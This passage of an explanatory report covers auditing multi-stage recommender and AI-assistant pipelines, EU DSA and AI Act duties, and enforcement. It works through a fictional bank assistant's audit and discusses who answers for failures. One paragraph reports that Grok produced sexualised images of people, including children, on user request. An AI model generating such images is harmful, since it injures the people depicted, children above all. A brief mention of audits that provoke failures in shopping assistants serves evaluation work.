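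Uprank Bridging had no clear effect, perhaps because constructive posts don't change people's feelings much, or perhaps because the platforms' earlier stages had left few such posts to promote. Testing the same ranker on a fuller set of candidates would separate these explanations, but would require the platforms' cooperation. The difference between Uprank Bridging and the version that also moved hostile posts down was not itself significant, so we shouldn't credit the extra step alone.

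The new rankers reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. This is evidence that X's feed was not maximizing these users' desktop time, but it doesn't show whether X had a different objective or was pursuing this one badly. The result also doesn't cover phone use, because the extension could not reach phones.

Over six months, the platform's own stages can also react. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that recommendations shape a user's history, which then shapes later recommendations. If the extension leads someone to like more news, the platform may start retrieving more news. A long experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the added stage and the platform's response to it.

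### Test accounts

Researchers can choose a user's history by using accounts they control, often called sock puppets. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a study of TikTok, researchers clone a test account so that several copies start with the same history. They can then use a different feed control, such as "Not Interested", on each copy. This is the closest an outsider gets to replay. It can identify a control's effect on the whole feed, but not whether the control acts on retrieval, on the ranker or in a separate filter. The researchers also note that a detectable change may still be much smaller than users expect.

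Outsiders can sometimes trace a result to part of a system by using what they know about its structure. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 election and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from being shown to people who did not follow them. Posts from accounts a user doesn't follow come through a separate candidate source, so this result applies to that source and the stages that filter and rank its posts. A finding about all posts would have combined these with posts from accounts the user followed.

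A study can also hold the candidates fixed. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to look left-leaning or right-leaning, then studied only the comments. If two accounts open the same video, the comments come from much the same pool, even if TikTok's feed would have recommended different videos to each account. Differences in which comments appear first then point to the stages that select and order comments.

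Outsiders can also build a list of everything that could have appeared in an answer and check what is missing. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) compared AI recommendations of restaurants, cafés and bars with a complete census of the venues in a market. Once the analysis allowed for the number of reviews, whether a venue appeared had no clear association with its rating, but it was associated with how well documented the venue was. This method separates whether a venue appears from where it ranks, but it can't show whether a missing venue was lost at retrieval or left out when the language model chose what to mention.

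The same study shows how fragile such results can be. In a preliminary analysis, being listed by third-party data providers seemed to raise a venue's odds of appearing by 70%. But the program that matched venue names had made more errors for venues those providers did not list, and the association disappeared after the researchers corrected the errors.

Test accounts also behave more predictably than people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* proposes using AI agents to run these accounts so that their behaviour varies more. This would make the inputs more realistic, but researchers would still see only the algorithm's outputs.

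### What European law opens to outsiders

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the first supranational law to address how transparent and controllable recommenders are, according to Reviglio and Fabbri (2024). Some of its rules apply to online platforms in general, and others only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What it requires | Who has to comply | What it can show about stages |
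|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters in the terms and conditions | Online platforms | Main criteria, usually for the whole system |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks and reduce them | Largest services | Whatever detail the company includes |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Largest services | Whether the company met each duty |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and researchers | Largest services | Potentially a single stage |

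Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to disclose the criteria that matter most in determining what a user is shown. A platform can name watch history and location without saying whether they affect retrieval, ranking or both. *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, says that platforms must explain the relative importance of the parameters but need not list every one. It adds that the duty does not cover search engines. This exclusion matters for AI assistants because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

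Audits under Article 37 are of limited help in locating a fault. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company complied with its duties, so the report is organized by legal duty rather than by pipeline stage. The company may also remove confidential information before publication. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the risk assessments and audits as long, legalistic and hard to understand. Amnesty found that X's risk assessments gave too little detail about the effects of its recommender. It is unclear how often auditors have tested retrieval, filtering and ranking separately, so an opinion is best read as covering the whole system unless the report describes a test of one stage.

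Article 40 provides the most access. Regulators can ask a company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can access data that is already public. A log of which posts entered and left each stage would distinguish the three histories of the flooded-street picture. But the law does not define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer aggregated, predefined datasets. Article 40 also doesn't clearly entitle researchers to have a company run a new experiment, which they would need to test how the stages interact.

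Even public data may not match what people see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) checks this by comparing more than 4,000 posts, collected with test accounts on TikTok and Instagram, with what the platforms' research tools return. If those tools omit a post, a study that relies on them would lose it before any analysis began.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission has issued fines under the DSA, but it has not yet issued a final decision about how a social media feed ranks posts. In December 2025 it issued its first fine, €120 million, to X for its misleading blue checkmark and inadequate advertising archive (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026) and for restricting researchers' access to public data (European Interest, *Digital Services Act*). On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and data access and gave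 it six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). Researchers may therefore not see the full result until January 2027.

The cases about feeds are at an earlier stage. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 over addictive design, including its recommender. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports similar preliminary findings in July about Instagram and Facebook. In November the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok's feed can draw users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. Its public summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. Retrieval based on past behaviour, the ranker, or a weak rule on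 variety could cause this. A regulator can require TikTok to reduce the risk without determining which of them is responsible.

Decisions about online shops have gone into more detail. According to the extracts in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission found that AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly and that sellers could avoid its compliance checks by putting products in the wrong category. These findings about particular stages may have been easier to make because an illegal product that passes a check is clearly a failure, whereas a feed that promotes sad videos may be working as its designers intended.

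What the Commission learns from internal records may stay private. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the public could read the X decision only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. The Commission generally presumes that the evidence it collects should remain confidential.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children and sees the Commission's pending investigation as a test of whether the law works. The image model, the filters on requests and X's distribution of the results are all possible points of failure.

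### Duties along the AI supply chain

The EU's AI Act divides duties by a company's role. The maker of a general-purpose model must document it and tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limits. Makers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents.

A company that builds a system on such a model and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider. If the Act classes the system's use as high-risk, the provider has to manage the risks of the whole system and make sure the system can keep logs automatically. The provider and its suppliers generally have to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. An organisation that uses a high-risk system (a "deployer" in the Act) has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least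 six months.

A company also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The maker of the language model in the bank's help assistant has to document one of the six stages. The bank built the other five and is the provider of the assistant. Answering questions about card fees is not a high-risk use, so the Act does not require the bank to log what each stage discards. If the bank used a similar pipeline to decide who was creditworthy, the high-risk duties would cover the compliance rule and the reranker as well as the model.

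Those duties may not apply yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through the Digital Omnibus, which the EU has since finalised, as Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) notes. Social media recommenders are also missing from the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Fabbri asks in a thesis whether that was a missed opportunity. Most of the documentation the Act requires goes to business customers and authorities, so outside researchers get much less from it than from Article 40 of the DSA.

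### How much access outsiders should get

Researchers argue that without better access to data, nobody independent can check whether a platform's safety measures work. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) makes this point about Meta's new protections for teenagers. X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool a year later. Gauthier and colleagues report that working independently left them with a smaller sample and meant relying on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. But when researchers work with a platform, readers may doubt the results because the company helped to produce them.

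Companies have reasonable objections to disclosure. A log of candidate posts can reveal a person's interests, even for posts the person never saw. Disclosing exact filter thresholds would help spammers stay just below them, and a ranking formula may be a trade secret. In their Freshfields guide, the lawyers Ehlen, Riede and McHugh say that the law's success will depend on balancing transparency against privacy and commercial interests. Article 40 already addresses some of these concerns. Vetted researchers must show that they can protect the data, and a company can ask to have a request changed if meeting it would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security.

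These objections are much weaker against giving vetted researchers counts for each stage than against publishing everything. Suppose X reported that it had retrieved 40% of eligible local news posts for users who did not follow the authors, filtered out 10% of those and shown 5% of the rest. Researchers could then tell where most of the posts were lost without seeing a weight, a threshold or anyone's reading history. The company should not choose the categories alone, because a loss that affects only flood photographs could go unnoticed in a total for all local news.

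But counts alone can't establish whether the lost posts would otherwise have reached anyone. For that, someone has to change the stage and rerun the rest of the pipeline, either inside the company or in a secure environment where researchers choose the test and the company keeps the data.

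## A stage-by-stage audit, worked through

Outside researchers can't switch off a stage of someone else's product, but the bank can do this with its own help assistant. Suppose customers keep complaining about its answers on how to dispute a fee, and the bank asks its internal audit department to find out why. The department could work in this order:

1. State the disputed outcome and the standard for judging it.
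2. List the stages, their owners and their objectives.
3. Check that the logs allow replay.
4. Measure the losses at each boundary between stages.
5. Replace stages or switch them off, singly and in pairs.
6. Name the objective behind the fault.
7. Assign the follow-up.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a similar framework for internal audits, moving from scoping and mapping to collecting documents, testing and reflection. The framework borrows heavily from aerospace, medicine and finance. It is meant for use before a product launches, when a company can still abandon the project. The bank's assistant is already in use, but most of the method still applies.

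### The dispute and the standard

The auditors draw 200 questions at random from all those customers asked about disputing a fee. A sample of complaints alone would contain almost no successes, so it couldn't show how often the assistant fails. The auditors define the disputed outcome as a wrong or missing answer. An answer is correct if a customer who follows it would send the right form to the right place before the deadline. The auditors write these definitions down before they look at any stage, because someone who already suspects the reranker might choose a standard that makes it look bad.

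The standard has to come from the system objective, not from the stages' own tests. Raji and colleagues similarly note that a power plant can run reliably and still pollute.

Two employees who know the dispute procedure then mark the answers. If a language model suggests marks, the employees should record their own first. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The help raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, but the participants often accepted the agents' assessments with little change.

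### Owners and hidden links

The auditors already have a list of stages and objectives. They add the owner of each stage and the manager who approved all six for use together. Raji and colleagues recommend mapping the whole system, especially where several models feed one product, recording who contributed what, and conducting interviews. Following the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, they warn that a local decision can be correct in its limited context and still cause trouble when combined with other decisions.

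At the bank, interviews might reveal that the 12-month rule shapes the reranker's training data as well as its daily input, a link missing from every diagram of the running product. The reranker learns from clicks, and customers can click only on pages that the rule let through. The compliance team may not know how the reranker learns, and the reranker's owner may never have thought about the rule.

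The auditors won't be able to complete the map. The company that supplies the language model may add its own instructions to the bank's prompt. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in such a chain sees only its own prompt, so it can't tell whether a bias comes from its own instructions, someone else's, or the combination. The auditors should mark these gaps so that nobody later assumes "no fault found" covers them.

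### Records for each kind of stage

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a fictional case much like this one. A customer follows a bank chatbot's guidance on mortgages, and the bank's underwriters later call the recommended product unsuitable. Investigators need to know which model version, prompt template and generation settings were in use at the time, who approved them, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many companies they would have to piece this together from configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

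Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological, tamper-evident log of changes and approvals. Prompts, search indexes and safety policies get version numbers just as models do, and the log records who made each change and when. This traceability lets the bank reconstruct which settings and decisions produced an output and who was responsible for them.

Replay also requires a record of each request. The bank would need something like this:

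| Kind of stage | Record to keep | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The query as sent, the index and embedder versions, all 50 pages with their scores | Have staff find the right page by hand, then check whether it is among the 50; raise the cutoff |
| Rule | The rule's version, the page dates it used, every page it dropped | Switch it off; move the limit; check dropped pages for accuracy |
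| Ranker | The model version, the score and position of every page, including those it cut | Substitute the five pages that best answer the question |
| Router | The available models, their predicted quality and cost, the weight on cost, the choice made | Send the same request to each model and compare the answers |
| Generator | The complete prompt after assembly, the model version and settings, the answer | Supply the right page alone, then with the other four; remove instructions one at a time |
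| Classifier | The text it checked, its score, the threshold, the policy version, the verdict | Move the threshold; have staff label blocked answers and a sample of allowed ones |

Companies are most likely to lack records of the discarded items. A log of the five pages that reached the language model would be enough to check the generator, but it would not show whether the search, the rule or the reranker lost the right page.

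An assistant that could also file the dispute would need more records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes logging the action the model proposed, the verdict of each safeguard, any human approval, the command that actually ran, and what it changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning varies between versions, raises privacy concerns, and may be something the supplier forbids customers to log. *AgentTrace* (2026) records reasoning too. Reasoning can provide leads, as it did when Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity incidents, but the bank would still need a rerun to confirm them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that such logs have no common format yet, so records from different suppliers may be hard to combine.

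Before changing anything, the auditors rerun all 200 questions exactly as they were. The same pages should appear at each boundary, and the number of correct answers should barely change. If it changes by more than the language model's usual variation, the log is missing something.

### Where the right page disappears

Here are the invented results for the 200 questions:

| Point in the pipeline | Questions still on course | Losses at this step |
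|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | – |
| Right page among the 50 search results | 180 | 20 |
| Right page survives the 12-month rule | 90 | 90 |
| Right page reaches the final five | 80 | 10 |
| Language model answers correctly | 72 | 8 |
| Classifier lets the answer through | 72 | 0 |

The assistant fails on 128 questions. The rule is the first stage to lose the right page in 90 of them, and the reranker is the first in 10. The reranker looks good, since it keeps 80 of the 90 right pages it receives. If it did equally well with the pages that the rule now drops, switching off the rule would double the number of correct answers, from 72 to 144.

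The table also gives little information about the last stages. The eight losses after the reranker could be due to the language model itself or to the router sending questions to a cheap model. The auditors can tell which by sending the eight questions to the costly model. The classifier blocked nothing, but people who ask how to dispute a fee are rarely asking for financial advice, so testing the classifier would take a different set of questions.

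### Two repairs, separately and together

When the auditors switch off the rule, correct answers rise to 99, far short of 144. All 180 pages now reach the reranker. The reranker still keeps the same 80 newer pages but only 30 of the 90 that the rule used to drop, for a total of 110 pages. The language model answers correctly for 90% of these, as it did before.

Recounting the losses shows where to look next. With the rule on, the reranker lost 10 right pages, and with the rule off it loses 70. So the auditors test the two stages as a pair. They replace the reranker with a perfect one, meaning that staff make sure the right page is among the five whenever it is available. These are the numbers of correct answers:

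| | Existing reranker | Perfect reranker |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule on** | 72 | 81 |
| **Rule off** | 99 | 162 |

Dropping the rule alone gains 27 answers and perfecting the reranker alone gains 9, a total of 36. Doing both gains 90. The other 54 come from the interaction:

162 − 99 − 81 + 72 = 54.

Removing the rule is enough to correct the answer for 27 questions, and using a better reranker is enough for 9. Another 54 need both repairs, because the rule drops the right page and the reranker would have dropped it too.

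The bank might still want to divide the 90 between the two stages. If it drops the rule first, the rule gets credit for 27 answers and the reranker for the remaining 63. If it perfects the reranker first, the reranker gets 9 and the rule 81. Averaging the two orders equally, as the Shapley value does, assigns (27 + 81) / 2 = 54 to the rule and (9 + 63) / 2 = 36 to the reranker. This amounts to splitting the 54 shared questions down the middle. (It is a coincidence that the rule's share is also 54.)

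Counting first losses would have attributed 90 lost pages to the rule and 10 to the reranker. At a 90% success rate, that is 81 answers and 9, the same split that results from perfecting the reranker first. The rule's share is therefore the gain from dropping it after the reranker has been fixed.

The average is fairer to both teams, but it doesn't predict the result of any repair, since dropping the rule by itself will never gain 54 answers. The average might help the bank divide the cost of a joint project between two budgets. To decide what to repair, the bank needs the four numbers in the table.

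### The objectives behind the fault

The compliance rule drops old pages on the assumption that they are likely to be wrong. That assumption fails here, since staff who read the dropped pages would find that most still describe the dispute procedure accurately. But fees may change more often than procedures, so a sample of questions about one topic can't justify removing the rule for every topic. The auditors would have to repeat the test on questions for which the old pages are wrong and count the errors the rule prevents.

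The reranker's poor record with older pages has at least two possible explanations. It may have learned too little about them because the rule hid them from customers and so kept them out of the click data. Or customers may avoid them even when they see them, perhaps because the titles are dull. To find out, the bank could check some older pages for accuracy, show them to a small random group of customers, and record the clicks.

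If people click on the older pages as often as newer ones, the reranker mainly lacked data, and retraining it on the new clicks may be enough. If they rarely click on pages that would have answered their question, the reranker needs a label other than clicks, such as whether a page leads to a correct answer.

### Assigning the repairs

Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors and engineers write the repair plan together and decide in advance what level of performance is acceptable. At the bank, the compliance team could have the correct older pages reissued, while the reranker's owner retrains the model. Someone with authority over both teams has to coordinate the work.

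The two teams should judge their repairs together. If the reranker's owner finishes first and tests the new model with the old rule still in place, even a perfect model will correct only 9 more answers in 200. A manager could reasonably cancel the project based on that result, although the same model would correct 63 more once the older pages were back.

After the repairs, the auditors run the 200 questions again. The four practitioners whom Park, Barreto and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of evidence: which cases an audit had covered, how it had produced its findings, and whether the failures still occurred after a fix. The auditors also need a fresh sample of questions, because the teams may have tuned their stages to the original ones. Even if the repairs work perfectly, 38 of the 200 answers will still be wrong, because the search misses the page in 20 cases and the language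 model misuses it in 18.

### Who answers for what

Who has to explain the failure is a separate question from which repairs would help. Li and colleagues follow Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, in treating accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can question and judge it. The forum might be the board's risk committee for the bank's teams, and a regulator or a court for the bank as a whole.

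A familiar obstacle is the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of locating responsibility for an outcome when many people contribute to it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this first among four barriers to accountability in computing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by Widder and Nafus suggesting that engineers take responsibility only for the components they directly control. The result, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), can be a "nobody's fault" environment in which everyone can plausibly blame someone else.

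Both teams can use the bank's figures to defend themselves in this way. The compliance team can argue that dropping its rule would have corrected only 27 of 128 wrong answers. The reranker's owner can argue that the model kept 80 of the 90 right pages it received. Both statements are true, but together they don't explain most of the avoidable errors.

The solution is to ask each of them about their own decisions. The compliance team is responsible for using age as a measure of accuracy and for never checking how many correct pages its rule removed. The reranker's owner is responsible for training on clicks and for testing the model only on pages that had passed the rule. Whoever approved the combination is responsible for launching it without testing the two stages together. Of the 90 avoidable errors, 54 depended on both stages.

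These numbers do not measure blame, which also depends on what each party could have known. The compliance team could have checked the dropped pages at any time. The reranker's weakness stayed hidden while the rule was on, so the reranker's owner has a better excuse, unless someone had asked how the model would perform if the bank relaxed the rule. The approver may have an excuse too. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists formal responsibility without authority among the conditions that prevent accountability. If the approver had no power to change a compliance rule or delay the launch, the executives who set up the job that way should be held accountable.

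The auditors work for the bank, and Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. One safeguard is to file every finding with the two runs that support it, identical except for one stage, as Li and colleagues do. An outside reviewer can then repeat a sample of these comparisons.

### Should only the bank answer?

A customer who missed a deadline doesn't need any of this analysis to deserve compensation. On one view, only the organisation that deploys the whole system should be responsible for it, regardless of what happened inside. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, defends a version of this view for high-risk AI. He proposes that a single operator, the party that controls the system and profits from it, should pay for any harm without proof of fault.

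His main reason is that untangling causes is slow and expensive. He imagines a driver with an AI-controlled artificial arm who dies in a crash. The cause could have been the driver's mistake, a nerve signal the arm misread, bad servicing by a technician, or some combination of these. Joint liability doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first show that each company was at least partly liable. A single operator that knows it will pay can buy insurance and spread the cost through its prices. It can also combine many small claims into one case against a supplier, which no individual customer could afford to bring.

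Regulators often reason similarly. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that a regulator has to treat the firm using the AI as the primary responsible party, because the firm governs the service in which the AI acts. It cites the Dutch tax authority, whose scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence.

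British financial rules also make certain senior managers personally responsible. In a 2026 review of AI for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, no respondent argued for changing that approach, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026).

Reed and colleagues nevertheless object to placing the whole burden on the deploying firm. A model's developer knows its limits and the firm knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. A failure can also result from choices that were each reasonable on their own. The firm may then be liable for risks it could neither understand nor control. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm primarily responsible but regulate its suppliers too.

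The case for a single answerable party is strong for the bank's assistant, because the bank built both of the stages at fault. Bertolini's proposal would not cover the assistant, however, because it is not a high-risk system. The objection from Reed and colleagues would matter more if the language model's 18 remaining errors came from instructions that its supplier had added without telling the bank.

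The audit is still necessary if the bank has to pay. Compensating customers does not fix the rule or the reranker, and the bank would probably have to show what a supplier's component did to recover money from that supplier. Reed and colleagues warn that careful monitoring produces evidence against the firm that does it, so firms may prefer not to monitor closely. Liability without fault weakens that motive, because the bank would owe its customers the same amount whether or not it had tested the two stages. Bertolini himself doubts that liability rules do much to make products safer in advance, though, and has more trust in safety regulation and companies' concern for their reputation.
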